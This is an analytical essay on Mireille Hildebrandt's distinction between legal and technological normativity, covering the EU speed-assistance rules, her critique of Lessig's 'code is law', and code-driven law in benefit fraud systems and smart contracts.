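# Mireille Hildebrandt on legal and technological normativity and "code is law"

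## Legal normativity: how written law guides conduct

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt uses the terms legal normativity and technological normativity to compare how legal rules guide people with how devices and infrastructures do. A speed limit sign guides drivers through a legal rule, while a car that cannot exceed the limit guides them through its construction. Both keep traffic slow, but a driver who passes the sign can still speed and later dispute the fine before a judge. The limited car prevents speeding, so its driver has no fine to dispute.

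Hildebrandt made this comparison in *Legal and Technological Normativity* (2008), while she was a senior researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and associate professor of legal theory at Erasmus University Rotterdam. She was responding to "ambient intelligence", a then unrealised vision of everyday surroundings full of hidden sensors that monitor people in real time and act on what they detect. She worried that such surroundings would enforce rules and sort people by profile without giving them any means to object.

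Hildebrandt uses "normativity" to mean the way a rule or a technology induces, enforces, inhibits or rules out behaviour. The term does not imply moral approval, so an unjust statute has normativity too. An effect on behaviour counts whether or not the person who drafted the rule or designed the technology intended it.

### The rule of law and its paradox

Hildebrandt wants to preserve the rule of law, for which she often uses the German word *Rechtsstaat*. The rule *of* law requires that citizens can use the law against the government. If a government only acts through statutes, as an autocrat's can, lawyers call it rule *by* law. Hildebrandt sees a paradox in the rule of law, because the authority of the state protects people from the authority of the state. A homeowner who sues a ministry over a demolition order, for example, appeals to a judge whom the state appoints and pays. This works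 only because the state divides its powers among legislature, administration and courts, so that one can restrain another.

### Regulative and constitutive rules

Legal rules guide conduct in different ways. Hildebrandt borrows the distinction between regulative and constitutive rules from the American philosopher John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A regulative rule guides an action that people can perform with or without the rule. Her example is the speed limit, since a driver who breaks it is still driving. A constitutive rule sets conditions that must be met for the action to take place at all. Where the law requires couples to register their marriage in the civil registry, a couple who skip registration are unmarried rather than illegally married, because registration is what counts as marrying.

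This draws on Searle's division between brute facts, which exist independently of human institutions, and institutional facts, which depend on them. He connects the two with the formula "X counts as Y in context C." Driving a car would be a brute fact and marriage an institutional one. Hildebrandt accepts the distinction as a tool of analysis but denies that it sorts the world into two kinds of thing. Under the traffic code, for instance, driving on a public road counts as being a "road user." The code thereby constitutes the road user, and its other provisions regulate how fast that road user may go. Whether a fact is brute or institutional thus depends on one's perspective. She adds that even brute facts depend partly on the biology of whoever perceives them, so that a bat perceives something other than the wall we see, but her argument does not need this claim.

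The driving licence shows the limits of a constitutive legal rule. Legislators can set the conditions for being legally competent to drive, and someone who violates them loses that competence but not the capacity to drive. The law can therefore constitute the status of licensed driver, but not the act of driving. Hildebrandt attributes this limit to the medium of modern law, written text, which cannot physically stop a person from driving.

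Hildebrandt, following the Dutch jurist J. F. Glastra van Loon, finds two aspects in legal norms that give them their force. The imperative aspect concerns the relation between government and citizen and rests on the state's power to coerce. The normative aspect (a narrower use of the word than in "normativity") concerns the relation between citizens, who feel that they owe it to each other to comply. A driver may slow down outside a school because of the police camera or because the other parents expect it, and quite possibly for both reasons.

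These aspects do not always occur together. A legislature may enact a norm that nobody follows, and people follow many norms that have no state behind them. Hildebrandt describes how people in societies without a state have to uphold norms by persuasion, revenge or war, which favors those with economic or military power. A state can offset the weaker party's disadvantage. Her example is "equality of arms", the requirement under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights that each side in a trial gets a fair chance to present its case. She therefore treats state coercion as a protection as well as a danger. Without the imperative aspect of law, the homeowner with the demolition order would have no court to go to.

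### From print to contestation

Hildebrandt's most distinctive claim about law is that writing and print are technologies, and that modern law would not be what it is without them. She argues that lawyers overlook this because they take text for granted. The 2008 paper outlines the argument. A more detailed version appears in *From oral to written law*, part of a 2007 report she wrote with Bert-Jaap Koops for FIDIS, a European research network on identity.

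The argument starts with oral law, which exists in memory and ritual. People have to meet face to face to establish what the law is, which keeps communities small. Once a king can have his law written down, it can bind people he will never meet, but he loses control over its meaning. A speaker can correct a listener who has misunderstood, but the author of a text is usually absent when someone reads it, so the reader has to interpret it. In a well-known example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park leaves open whether the ban covers roller skates.

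Readers still cannot interpret the text however they like. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, a later restatement, Hildebrandt points out that a text open to any interpretation would have no meaning. The text therefore gains some independence from its readers as well as from its author. In the 2008 paper she applies this to the United States Constitution. Judges have to find an application that the words allow and that suits circumstances the framers never saw. They cannot settle a case merely by asking what the framers intended, and they cannot decide it arbitrarily.

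In the age of manuscripts, scholars commented for centuries on a limited number of primary works, and clerks introduced errors whenever they copied a law. Printers produced identical copies in large numbers, and statutes, judgments and commentaries soon multiplied. These texts referred to each other and sometimes conflicted. According to FIDIS, their abundance created the need for order. Legislators responded with codes that arranged a whole field, such as criminal law or private law, and with a strict ranking of legal sources. Scholars and judges developed doctrine, the body of settled interpretation that keeps courts from deciding similar cases in contradictory ways.

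Hildebrandt dates the professionalisation of legal practice to the last five centuries and connects it with the growing volume of printed text. Lawyers gained a monopoly on interpreting the law and the task of keeping it coherent. This served both the government, which wanted its policies carried out, and citizens, who wanted to know their legal position. It also gave the law some independence from politics, because a judge has to fit a new decree into existing statutes and precedents, not just follow the wishes of whoever issued it. The legislature cannot fix in advance what its words will mean in every case, so an official's reading of a statute is only one reading, and a citizen can put another to a court. Hildebrandt uses "contestability" to mean this possibility of disputing how a norm is interpreted or applied, ultimately before an independent judge.

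The argument depends most on its final step, which is also its least secure. A text can be open to several readings, but that does not settle who chooses among them. A ruler can reserve the choice for himself, and a learned profession can serve him as easily as restrain him.

### Decrees, courts and the medium of law

Hildebrandt's own account of the history supports this doubt. Printed law first strengthened rulers. According to FIDIS, it gave kings and emperors an unprecedentedly consistent hold over their subjects, through civil servants who all worked from identical instructions. FIDIS also connects the printed codes with the police states of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Law at a Crossroads* (Hildebrandt 2010) likewise describes printed law as at first an instrument of sovereign power, which gained a measure of autonomy between ruler and subjects only with the move from absolutism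 to the rule of law. If print served both regimes, it cannot by itself explain why one gave way to the other.

China is a further test, since printing flourished there long before Gutenberg. FIDIS's *From modern law to ambient law?*, a companion chapter of the 2007 report, replies that Chinese printers used woodblocks and so could not compose any number of texts from a small set of letters. It argues that China therefore never had the volume of print that overwhelmed European lawyers. This reply is possible but weak, because Chinese and European government differed in much besides printing methods, and one comparison cannot isolate the effect of movable letters.

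Perhaps, then, contestability comes from courts far more than from text. A citizen can argue over an ambiguous statute but has no remedy without an independent judge. Hildebrandt grants much of this. In a note in the 2008 paper, she describes the rule of law as something the modern state makes possible. In *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*, Hildebrandt (2016) follows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in holding that the task is to build and sustain institutions that allow contestation. She also recalls Montesquieu's aim of preventing the legislature and the administration from judging their own cases, which leaves the final decision to an independent third party.

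The text still matters even when courts decide disputes. If every rule had one fixed meaning, judges could hear disputes about facts, such as whether the camera measured the speed correctly, but not about what the rule requires. People can dispute what a rule requires because written language can be interpreted in more than one way, and the court has the authority to end that dispute.

De Vries and Van Dijk (2013), two of Hildebrandt's colleagues in Brussels, made a more radical criticism. In *A Bump in the Road. Ruling out Law from Technology*, a chapter in *Human Law and Computer Law*, which Hildebrandt and Gaakeer (2013) edited, they object to explaining law by its medium at all. They quote Hildebrandt's statement that the printing press was the "condition of possibility" for written law to serve the state, democracy and the rule of law. They argue that such explanations presuppose a split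 between the content of law and the material that carries it, which they trace to Aristotle's distinction between form and matter. Accepting this split, they argue, leads to two truisms, that law has something immaterial about it and something material. They also note, drawing on the legal historian Harold Berman, that jurists came to treat law as a systematic body of abstract rules in the twelfth century, some three hundred years before Gutenberg.

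De Vries and Van Dijk take their alternative from Bruno Latour, the French anthropologist who studied the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, by following its files from desk to desk. For Latour, law is a way of making connections. Their example is a speeding driver. A pedestrian shouts that the driver is not allowed to go so fast and calls the police, who photograph the car. A register links the number plate to a name, and a prosecutor summons the driver. His lawyer may plead that he was rushing home to an injured child, or that the court lacks jurisdiction. Each step ties the act more firmly to the person who did it and to the law as a whole. When a new technology arrives, De Vries and Van Dijk would ask whether people still make these connections, whatever the medium.

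This account describes what happens between the road sign and the fine better than a theory of print does. It is less useful for explaining why the procedure allows argument at all, which Hildebrandt attributes to the openness of written words. De Vries and Van Dijk also concede in a footnote that they present the materialist arguments very superficially.

Hildebrandt answers the charge of determinism with the concept of an affordance, which she takes from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is what an environment makes possible for those who live in it, and in the 2016 article she distinguishes making something possible from causing or determining it. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, a study from the research project on computational law that she led, applies this distinction to history, arguing that the spread of print neither caused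 nor logically implied the rule of law but "merely afforded" it. Whether citizens can in fact contest decisions depends on institutions in which one power checks another.

This is milder than her 2008 claim that script and print constitute modern law. The two statements are compatible if print was necessary for modern law but not sufficient for the rule of law, in which case the police states are not a counterexample. The twelfth-century jurists are a stronger objection, because they show that manuscripts could already sustain a systematic body of law, which print can at most have extended and intensified. But those jurists also worked from written texts, so their example is consistent with the more modest claim that disputes over the meaning of a legal rule have relied on words that more than one party can read and interpret differently.

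## Technological normativity: how devices guide conduct

A car that cannot exceed the speed limit guides its driver without a written rule or a judge to apply it. To compare this kind of guidance with law, Hildebrandt needed a definition that did not presuppose a legislator. She defines technological normativity as "the way a particular technological device or infrastructure actually constrains human actions". She uses "constrains" to cover "inviting or enforcing, inhibiting or prohibiting types of behaviour".

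As with normativity in general, the definition does not imply moral approval. A lock constrains someone whether it keeps a burglar out or a kidnapped person in. By leaving morality aside, Hildebrandt avoids a dispute over whether artefacts have moral significance or are even moral actors. The word "actually" in the definition also makes the designer's intention irrelevant.

Hildebrandt also uses "constraint" in a wider sense than ordinary speech does. She argues that constraints rule out some actions but also make action possible. A staircase forces everyone in a building to climb at the same place and pitch, but without it they would not reach the first floor. In a note, she restates the definition in terms of affordances, and her verbs further specify what an affordance triggers or allows.

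### The Berlin key and unplanned effects

Some constraints are deliberate. Hildebrandt takes an example from Latour, a type of key for the street doors of Berlin apartment houses. A resident who unlocks the door cannot pull the key back out. To get it back, she has to push it through the keyhole, go in, and turn it on the other side, which locks the door behind her. A landlord who wants the door locked no longer needs a notice in the hallway, because the designer has delegated enforcement to the key. The resident can still leave the door open, but she cannot close it, take the key and leave the door unlocked.

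Many other effects of devices are unplanned. Hildebrandt observes that people usually call these side effects, even when they outweigh the intended ones. There is good reason to count them as technological normativity, because the person affected faces the same options whether or not anyone intended the effect. A definition limited to intended rules would also miss much of ambient intelligence, which she expected companies to run for profit. A company that sorts its customers by profile may not intend to regulate anyone.

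In *Digisprudence*, the legal scholar Laurence Diver (2022) discusses a similar case from Leenes and Koops. They suggest that when programmers negligently write software that erodes privacy, the software in effect contains a rule that privacy is unimportant, though they admit that this stretches the word "rule" rather far. "Normativity" fits the case better, but it is a very broad concept. A badly placed pillar also has technological normativity, and the definition alone does not distinguish it from a police barrier. To tell them apart, one has to ask who chose the constraint and whether people can get round it.

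### Devices that leave a choice and devices that do not

Hildebrandt uses an imagined smart home to show how devices can be regulative or constitutive. A meter measures the household's energy use and the resulting carbon emissions. Displays could show the occupants how much they are consuming while they cook, shower or mow the lawn. These displays are regulative because the occupants can change their habits or ignore the figures. Alternatively, once consumption passes a threshold, the house could switch off the lights in empty rooms and block the washing machine for the rest of the day. The block is constitutive because staying under the threshold is a condition of using the machine.

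This classification does not depend on who set the threshold. The machine stays off whether a legislature or an environmental agency designed the block and the electricity company installed it, or the occupants programmed it themselves. But occupants who chose their own threshold can presumably change it, so a block can prevent this evening's washing while leaving them in control of their energy use over the year.

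In her second example, sensors in a person's clothes measure heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature and other signs, and send the data to a database for profiling. For a diabetes patient, the profile might predict dangerously low insulin. If the system then blocks access to certain foods or activities, it is constitutive of that access. If it gives the patient the data, perhaps with advice on how to prevent an attack, it is regulative of the patient's eating, sport or driving.

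Hildebrandt concedes that regulative devices may not be gentle. Citing Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how people come to discipline themselves, she accepts that self-monitoring can enforce a norm more strictly than an automatic block, even if nobody gives advice. A locked refrigerator only controls access to what is inside it, while a patient who has learned to watch her own readings may apply them at every meal. Hildebrandt still keeps the distinction between regulative devices and those that block an action, because it shows that technology does not necessarily rule out choice. The distinction depends on whether a device leaves an alternative open, not on how strongly it influences people.

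### Five ways to slow a driver

A driver on a road with a 50 km/h limit can pass the speed sign at 70 and risk a fine, so the legal rule is regulative. A dashboard warning is also regulative, although its influence comes from a flashing light and not from the state, and ignoring the light carries no penalty of its own. A pedal that stiffens above 50 makes speeding a physical effort, but it is still regulative because she can press harder. Hildebrandt uses this pedal to show that engineers can build a legal rule into a car without determining how people drive it.

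A hard limiter holds the car at 50 however far the driver presses the pedal. Hildebrandt would class it as constitutive because it rules out non-compliance, although some legal theorists doubt that a constraint nobody can break is a norm. The limiter is constitutive only of going faster than 50 in this car, since the driver can still drive at lower speeds. Similarly, the blocked dishwasher in her smart home example rules out machine washing, but the residents can still wash the plates by hand. Whether a device is regulative or constitutive therefore depends on the particular action, and can change with how one describes that action.

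Hildebrandt cites research on detecting tired drivers and imagines linking the detector to the accelerator or the motor, so that the driver cannot continue once her measured fatigue passes a threshold. The link to the motor makes this arrangement constitutive of driving, whereas the same sensor connected to a buzzer would be regulative. European law has so far taken the milder approach. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the requirements for systems that warn drowsy or inattentive drivers.

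### Intelligent speed assistance in the European Union

The European Union also requires carmakers to install intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit from road signs, maps or other signals and reacts when the car exceeds it. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, the rule covers new models from July 2022 and all new cars from July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), amended in 2023, sets out the technical requirements.

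Every system must display the limit it has detected, at least when the car exceeds it. Beyond that, manufacturers can choose between a warning and speed control. The warning may be a stiffer pedal alone, or a flashing light combined with a sound, a vibrating pedal or a stiffer pedal. Speed control reduces engine power to bring the car down to the limit. The driver must be able to override it, for example by pressing the pedal harder, without having to floor it. Drivers can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on when they next start the car.

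All the permitted versions are therefore regulative. In the summer of 2026, several news outlets reported that the EU was considering satellite technology that would force cars to slow to the speed limit. Such technology would be constitutive. The Commission denied this, as Karlsson reported in *Falska ryktet?* (2026), and told the German magazine *auto motor und sport* in writing that it was not considering future versions with a mandatory speed cap.

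For manufacturers, however, the requirement is legally constitutive, because a model without compliant speed assistance does not receive type-approval, the official certification that it meets EU standards. Lawmakers have thus used a constitutive legal rule to put a regulative device into cars.

One practical reason for letting drivers override the system is that it can misread the speed limit, and a hard limiter would then hold the car to the wrong speed. The regulation distinguishes the "applicable speed limit", the legal maximum, from the "perceived speed limit", which the car determines. In the road test, the system must identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. It need not account for special conditions that change the national limit, such as the weather, the time of day or a trailer, and may assume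 the most common situation. The European Commission therefore requires the user instructions to explain that drivers remain responsible for observing the actual limit.

### Law and technology compared

The examples show differences between legal and technological normativity on four points.

| | Legal normativity | Technological normativity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The state, together with citizens' sense that they owe each other compliance | No authority needed, because the device works through its construction |
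| Room for disobedience | People can break a regulative rule and risk a sanction; an act that fails a constitutive rule has no legal effect | Ranges from full (a display) to none (a block) |
| Room for interpretation | Citizens and courts interpret the words, often after the event | Designers settle most questions beforehand, though users may find unplanned uses |
| Means of contest | A court can hear disputes about the facts and about what the rule requires | None unless designers or lawmakers provide it |

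Hildebrandt argues that technological normativity lacks the imperative aspect of legal norms, because the Berlin key needs no authority from the state to make a resident lock the door. She warns against inferring that devices are weak, and compares them with the norms of stateless societies, which favour the powerful. By the same reasoning, a device may favour whoever controls it, and the person it constrains has no equality of arms. A state can require a device, as the EU does with speed assistance, but the pedal would stiffen in the same way if the carmaker had installed the system voluntarily.

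Law and technology differ as much in when interpretation happens as in how much of it there is. A court can decide what a statute means after someone has broken it, but software that reduces engine power needs a definite figure at each moment, so someone has to decide beforehand how to handle the trailer. Hildebrandt does not conclude that technology is rigid by nature. She borrows the term "multistability" from the philosopher Don Ihde, for whom a technology never has just one way of fitting into people's lives. The stiffening pedal and the hard limiter are two designs for the same legal rule, though the choice between them is made before the driver gets in.

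A written decision can cancel a driver's legal competence but not her capacity to drive, since it changes neither the car nor her ability to operate it. A device can prevent her from driving but cannot cancel her legal competence. For example, a tired driver whose car has stopped on the hard shoulder cannot drive on, but she still holds a valid licence.

### Whether "constitutive" keeps its meaning

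In Searle's account, constitutive rules create institutional facts such as marriage. A blocked washing machine resembles an unregistered marriage in one respect, because no wash takes place and no marriage comes into existence.

They otherwise differ, because the registration rule creates a legal status that nobody could have without it, whereas the block only removes something people could already do. Searle's formula does not fit the block either, since nothing "counts as" anything else when a motor fails to start. The block works even if no one in the house knows about it, while a marriage depends on other people treating the couple as married.

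Technologies can also be creative. The washing machine made machine washing possible before anyone thought of blocking it. Hildebrandt also points out that marriage relies on technologies to record it, such as a written register or, in oral traditions, bracelets or a mark on the forehead. But a bracelet makes someone married only where a community accepts it as a sign of marriage.

Diver identifies a further difference in who gains power from a constitutive rule. The legal rules on contracts and wills enable citizens to create their own arrangements, whereas in software the designer creates the arrangements and users receive them. Chess players who tire of chess can play draughts on the same board, but software does not by default let its users adapt the rules in this way.

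When Hildebrandt calls a device "constitutive", she therefore keeps only part of Searle's meaning, namely that an action does not happen without it. In that limited sense, she is right that some technologies can be more constitutive than law. But they cannot replace law in creating statuses, because a registry computer can block an entry but cannot by itself make two people married.

### Diver's spectrum

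Diver keeps the terms regulative and constitutive but connects them with a spectrum of technological normativity. At the hard end, the designer has built a sequence of steps into the software that the user can only follow. Default settings leave more room because users can change them, but they tend not to. One remedy is to make users choose during installation without suggesting an answer. Microsoft, for example, had to offer Windows users in Europe a randomly ordered list of web browsers. At the open end, people find uses that the designer did not foresee. Some Twitter users arranged pictures so that the site's gallery grid displayed them like stills from a film.

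Even open software limits what its users can do. Instagram cannot calculate a tax return, and a user choosing a highlight colour for her profile is limited to the palette. For Diver, regulative freedom always lies within constitutive boundaries. Most devices are therefore both regulative and constitutive, and the useful task is to find where the designer has set those boundaries.

For finer distinctions he turns to Davis and Chouinard, who hold that artefacts can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. In their terms, a steep staircase allows most people to climb, discourages them from running and refuses anyone who needs a wheelchair. The classification depends on the user as well as the object.

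This vocabulary shows features of speed assistance that the two-way split hides. A warning that drivers could disable permanently and one that returns at every start would both be regulative, but the second puts more pressure on drivers who dislike it. The ban on making drivers floor the pedal keeps speed control away from the hard end. The European Commission also limited how long warnings may last, with a five-second limit for sound, to reduce annoyance. For two years from July 2024, it collected figures from manufacturers on how much drivers switched the systems off or overrode the limits. These figures directly measure what a device "actually" does to behaviour, as the 2008 definition requires.

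Even on a spectrum, however, designs that people can override need to be distinguished from those they cannot. A driver who can still press the stiff pedal can speed and later explain to a judge that she was taking someone to hospital, whereas a hard limiter prevents her from speeding at all. The six verbs also do not form a single scale. Diver counts requesting and allowing among the harder mechanisms, although both seem to leave the user a choice. His spectrum measures how much room a design leaves, which reveals little about how people respond to it. The diabetes patient's display would sit near the open end, yet she may follow it more strictly than she would obey a lock on the refrigerator.

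## "Code is law": Hildebrandt's criticism of Lessig and of law written in code

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the comparison between law and software famous with the slogan "code is law" in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Many people in the 1990s believed that governments could not regulate life on the internet. Lessig replied that whether they could depended on how engineers built the internet, and that businesses and governments were already changing it in ways that would make control easier. He updated the examples in *Code version 2.0* (2006) but kept the argument.

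Lessig asks what constrains a person who wants to smoke. The law forbids sales to minors and threatens punishment. Social norms require her to ask before lighting a cigarette in someone else's car, and her community stigmatises her if she doesn't. The market sets a price. The design of the cigarette matters too, because a strong smell limits where she can smoke it. Lessig calls this last constraint "architecture", which works by imposing physical burdens, and he counts all four as regulation. In cyberspace, the architecture is software and hardware, which determine, for example, whether a visitor needs a password and whether her purchases leave a trail.

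Lessig uses the slogan to compare code with law, not to define law. He concedes that the two differ. One difference is that legal restrictions reflect a society's deliberate choice of values, while those in code may not. He proposes to ignore the differences "for a bit" because the comparison is instructive. The slogan also does not imply approval. Someone always writes the code, so he wants people to ask who writes it and which values they build into it.

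Blockchain enthusiasts later gave the same words another meaning. A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain together and that is hard to alter. Programs stored on it can transfer money automatically, and for some users "code is law" means that whatever such a program executes is binding. If a faulty program pays a seller twice, the seller may keep the second payment under this meaning. In Lessig's sense, the program has regulated both parties, but whether the seller may keep the second payment is a separate question.

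### What Hildebrandt accepts and disputes

In 2008 Hildebrandt praised Lessig's book as ground-breaking and accepted his finding that law was losing ground to markets, social norms and especially code. She expected the problem to grow because ambient intelligence would extend cyberspace into homes, cars and clothes. She was also interested in his argument for using code to support constitutional democracy, but she objected that he treats law and code as separate domains. In her view, he overlooks that law already depends on a technology, the written and printed word, and that this dependence may be why law now struggles to protect citizens.

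The objection is partly right. In his diagrams, Lessig draws law and architecture as separate forces acting on the same person. But he also describes how each supports the other. For instance, statutes require builders to make buildings accessible to wheelchair users, and Germany placed its constitutional court in Karlsruhe, away from the capital, to reduce political pressure on the judges. He doesn't mention that the text of the law is itself a kind of architecture.

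This omission matters when a government compares ways to regulate. To get more people to wear seatbelts, Lessig suggests, it could require them by law, fund a campaign to stigmatise people who do not wear them, subsidise insurers that reward wearers, or make carmakers install an ignition lock. He asks which option is most efficient, though he adds elsewhere that an efficient measure can still be unjust. On Hildebrandt's argument, the ignition lock has a further drawback, because drivers cannot contest it as they can a fine.

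Hildebrandt also objects that Lessig has no answer to the democratic deficit that arises when governments implement policies through technology instead of law. She cites only the 1999 edition, and the charge is too strong against the 2006 edition, where Lessig discusses "indirection", in which a government uses another constraint to achieve what it could have ordered openly. He recounts that after the Supreme Court ruled against racial covenants in property deeds in 1948, local communities preserved segregation with zoning, railway tracks and highways that were hard to cross. Residents then appeared to live apart by choice, and no official had to defend the policy. He concludes that indirect regulation undermines accountability when it hides who is responsible, but he accepts speed bumps because drivers know they were put there deliberately.

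Lessig's main remedy is transparency. He argues that the public should be able to inspect the code of Carnivore, an FBI program for collecting a suspect's e-mails. The program's vendor was allowed to keep that code secret. For voting machines, he would accept certification by independent inspectors as a minimum.

Transparency meets only part of Hildebrandt's objection, because she also requires a democratic procedure to legitimise the use of code and a way for people to contest its application. Published code may show a voter how a voting machine counts, but it gives him no say in whether the state should use the machine. Mayer-Schonberger (2008) also argued, in *Demystifying Lessig*, that Lessig overvalues transparency, but his reason was that Lessig relies too heavily on informed choices in a market.

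According to an essay in Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, Lessig would entrust the choice of rules to politicians and judges instead of the market. Yet in the 2006 edition Lessig argues that Americans should currently trust neither Congress nor the courts with such choices. He identifies the democratic deficit and offers a partial remedy, but names no existing institution that could close it, so the criticism holds to that extent. Hildebrandt proposes that the people a technology will affect have a say while engineers are still developing it, and that courts be able to review its use.

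### From code beside law to law in code

Lessig was mostly concerned with code that regulates people alongside the law. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) examines code that is supposed to express the law itself. She uses "code-driven law" for legal norms or policies that a legislature, public authority or contracting party has written in computer code. This includes code that does not execute itself, such as a program that only advises an official. She asks whether an official who does not understand the advice, or has no power to depart from it, has really made the decision.

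Hildebrandt's definition of normativity also changed. In 2008 the designer's intention was irrelevant, but her 2020 chapter defines code-driven normativity as patterns of behaviour generated by code that "aims to influence human behaviour". Suppose an online benefit form logs people out after ten minutes because the programmer left a default setting in place, and slow typists give up. The logout has technological normativity under the 2008 definition but does not fit the 2020 one.

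She does not explain the change. The likely reason is that the chapter has a narrower subject, the translation of legal rules into code, which people do on purpose. She kept the wider idea in her textbook from the same year, *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (Hildebrandt, 2020), which defines techno-regulation as the regulatory effects of a technology "whether or not intended".

According to Hildebrandt, code imposes constraints on a norm that natural language does not. Programmers have to formalise the norm, which means turning it into "if this, then that" conditions from which a computer can deduce a result. They therefore have to disambiguate its terms by settling what falls under each one. This is an act of interpretation, and COHUBICOL notes that people can challenge the chosen interpretation only with huge effort, if at all. Nobody can assume that the code is complete and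 consistent either, because there are mathematical limits to what people can verify about programs.

The mathematical point is the weakest because it rules out only a general method for verifying every program, and programmers can often prove that a particular program meets its specification. Such a proof does not show that the specification covers every case a benefits office will encounter, and Hildebrandt's argument depends mainly on this practical gap.

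Code also changes the division of labour between legislature, administration and courts. Hildebrandt argues that code-driven law merges enactment, interpretation and application into "one stroke", because whoever writes the conditions also settles what they mean and what follows from them. Code therefore "scales the past" by applying what people learned from earlier decisions to all later cases, and "freezes the future" because it cannot adapt to circumstances its authors did not foresee.

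### A benefit stopped at a threshold

One example in Hildebrandt's chapter is a system that stops social security payments when it flags someone as probably committing fraud. Developers first train an algorithm on past cases to find factors, such as spending, that correlate with fraud. They then use these factors to estimate how likely each claimant is to be committing fraud, and the code fixes in advance the probability at which payments stop. Hildebrandt also cites a 2019 report by the organisation AlgorithmWatch about a "rogue algorithm" in Sweden that stopped payments to up to 70,000 unemployed people.

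Suppose the threshold is 80% and a claimant scores 83% because her spending rose after three large deposits. The deposits were a loan from her sister for their mother's funeral. Suppose the statute allows the agency to suspend benefits on "reasonable suspicion" that a claimant has deliberately concealed "income".

| The claimant's argument | Under the written norm | Within the code |
|---|---|---|
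| The deposits were a loan | A court can hear her evidence | She can enter this only if the program has a field for it |
| A loan is not "income" | A court can interpret the word | The developers have already chosen which deposits count |
| A score of 83% is not "reasonable suspicion" | A court can ask for evidence about her, not just about people like her | The score exceeds the threshold |
| Stopping the whole benefit is disproportionate | A court can consider the hardship it causes | Hardship has no effect unless the developers made it a condition |
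| The suspension violates a fundamental right | A court can apply the higher law | The program applies the same threshold |

If the developers allowed for loans, the claimant may be able to correct the facts within the code. She cannot dispute what the statute means, because the program contains numbers and conditions, not the words she wants to argue about. The statute also left open how much suspicion is reasonable. The program's threshold settles this, though legislators may never have voted on the number.

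The claimant can still go to court. Hildebrandt accepts that people can contest the system's output as long as the system is under the rule of law. But the judge would test the suspension against the written statute, so the remedy comes from outside the code, and the claimant may have no income in the meantime. Hildebrandt expects such lawsuits to multiply and legislatures to respond by restricting appeals. There is no evidence for this yet, but legislatures would have a motive, since every lawsuit reduces the savings from automation.

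Defenders of the system could reply that written rules are often just as rigid. A statute that ends a benefit when savings exceed a fixed sum, for example, leaves little to interpret. They could also reply that a prejudiced official may treat claimants less equally than a program would. In the textbook, Hildebrandt does not reject algorithmic decisions outright, because human decisions can also be unfair without anyone noticing. Her argument is therefore stronger for norms with open terms, such as "reasonable", than for norms that already consist of numbers and dates.

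### Exceptions and learning systems

Programmers could make the system more flexible by adding exceptions for loans, funerals and hardship. Hildebrandt answers that they can only add exceptions they foresee, so the code becomes more complicated and still lags behind events. They could avoid the need to foresee each case by having the program refer claimants to a human official whenever they object. Hildebrandt allows for this, arguing that people must be able to appeal on grounds such as unreasonableness or good faith in situations the programmers have not foreseen. But the flexibility then comes from the official who interprets those words, not from the code. The claimant must also be able to request the referral herself, since the program may not detect anything unusual about her case.

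In the textbook, Hildebrandt prefers software that challenges human judgment to software that replaces it. For instance, a high fraud score could prompt an official to ask about the deposits while the payments continue.

Developers could also let the system learn from new data, but Hildebrandt replies that someone still has to specify in advance what the system does at each score. Developers cannot train an algorithm on data from the future, so they have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones. The system may make this assumption false, because people adapt to predictions. If fraudsters learn that large deposits trigger a suspension, they will switch to cash, and a larger share of the people flagged will be innocent. Retraining could correct this, but only after some innocent people had lost their payments.

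More recent machine learning weakens part of her case. A language model can read the claimant's explanation in ordinary words and apply a term such as "reasonable" to it, although no programmer has defined the term, so automation no longer always requires disambiguation. But the model's reading is still only one interpretation, and the claimant still needs someone independent of the agency with the authority to reject it.

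### Smart contracts

The blockchain slogan "code is law" is more plausible for contracts than for benefits, because the parties to a contract choose to bind themselves. A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out an agreement, for example by transferring a digital asset when the buyer's payment arrives. Hildebrandt accepts that this might give the parties legal certainty if they agree on the code and it works. But if one of them cannot read code and relied on a conversation or document that differs from it, automatic execution undermines that certainty.

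A court may first have to decide whether there is a contract at all. Most contracts need no particular form, so sending a message to the program might count as accepting an offer. When Hildebrandt wrote the textbook, lawyers had not settled whether code can express the terms of a contract as a written document does. A buyer who cannot read code could argue that she never accepted the coded terms because the seller's advertising led her to expect something else. If she were right, the contract would be void. Or she could admit that she accepted the terms but ask the court to undo the contract because of mistake or fraud.

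Even a valid contract may require something other than what the program executes. Its legal effect often includes what the parties could reasonably expect in the circumstances, and a party may be released from performing by an event beyond its control. Hildebrandt gives the example of an employee who has to drive a truck from A to B within a reasonable time. The smart contract needs data from outside the blockchain to check whether he did, and someone has to decide beforehand which data count as a reasonable time. If a bridge collapses on his route, a court could excuse the delay, but a program without a condition for collapsed bridges would treat him as late.

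A court may also order a party to return a payment that the program has made. Recovering a payment made on a blockchain can be impossible in practice, because the payer may be unable to identify the recipient or sue him abroad. The blockchain slogan confuses whether a payment can be recovered with whether it was owed. Hildebrandt also discusses the legal scholar J. G. Allen, who expects code to become one layer of a "contract stack", together with spoken words, documents and conduct. Contract law would then adapt to smart contracts instead of being replaced by them.

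### Whether code-driven law is law

Hildebrandt concludes that code-driven "law" is not law but public administration or technological management (controlling behaviour through the design of technology). If the fraud detection system is public administration, the agency has to show that the law permits each suspension, and a court can review that justification. Even an accurate explanation of how the software arrived at 83% would not be enough, because it would not show that the suspension was lawful.

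The conclusion is harder to defend as a claim about what law is. Legal positivists, who identify law by its source and not by its merits, could count code as law if a competent legislature enacted it. Hildebrandt asks whether a democratic legislature could enact a statute in code, and whether this would depend on legislators and voters being able to read it, but she leaves the question open. Her conclusion is more convincing as a recommendation that courts should still make the final decision, which does not require denying that code can be law. Courts that can review written statutes could also review coded ones, provided the legislature had stated in ordinary language what the code was supposed to achieve.

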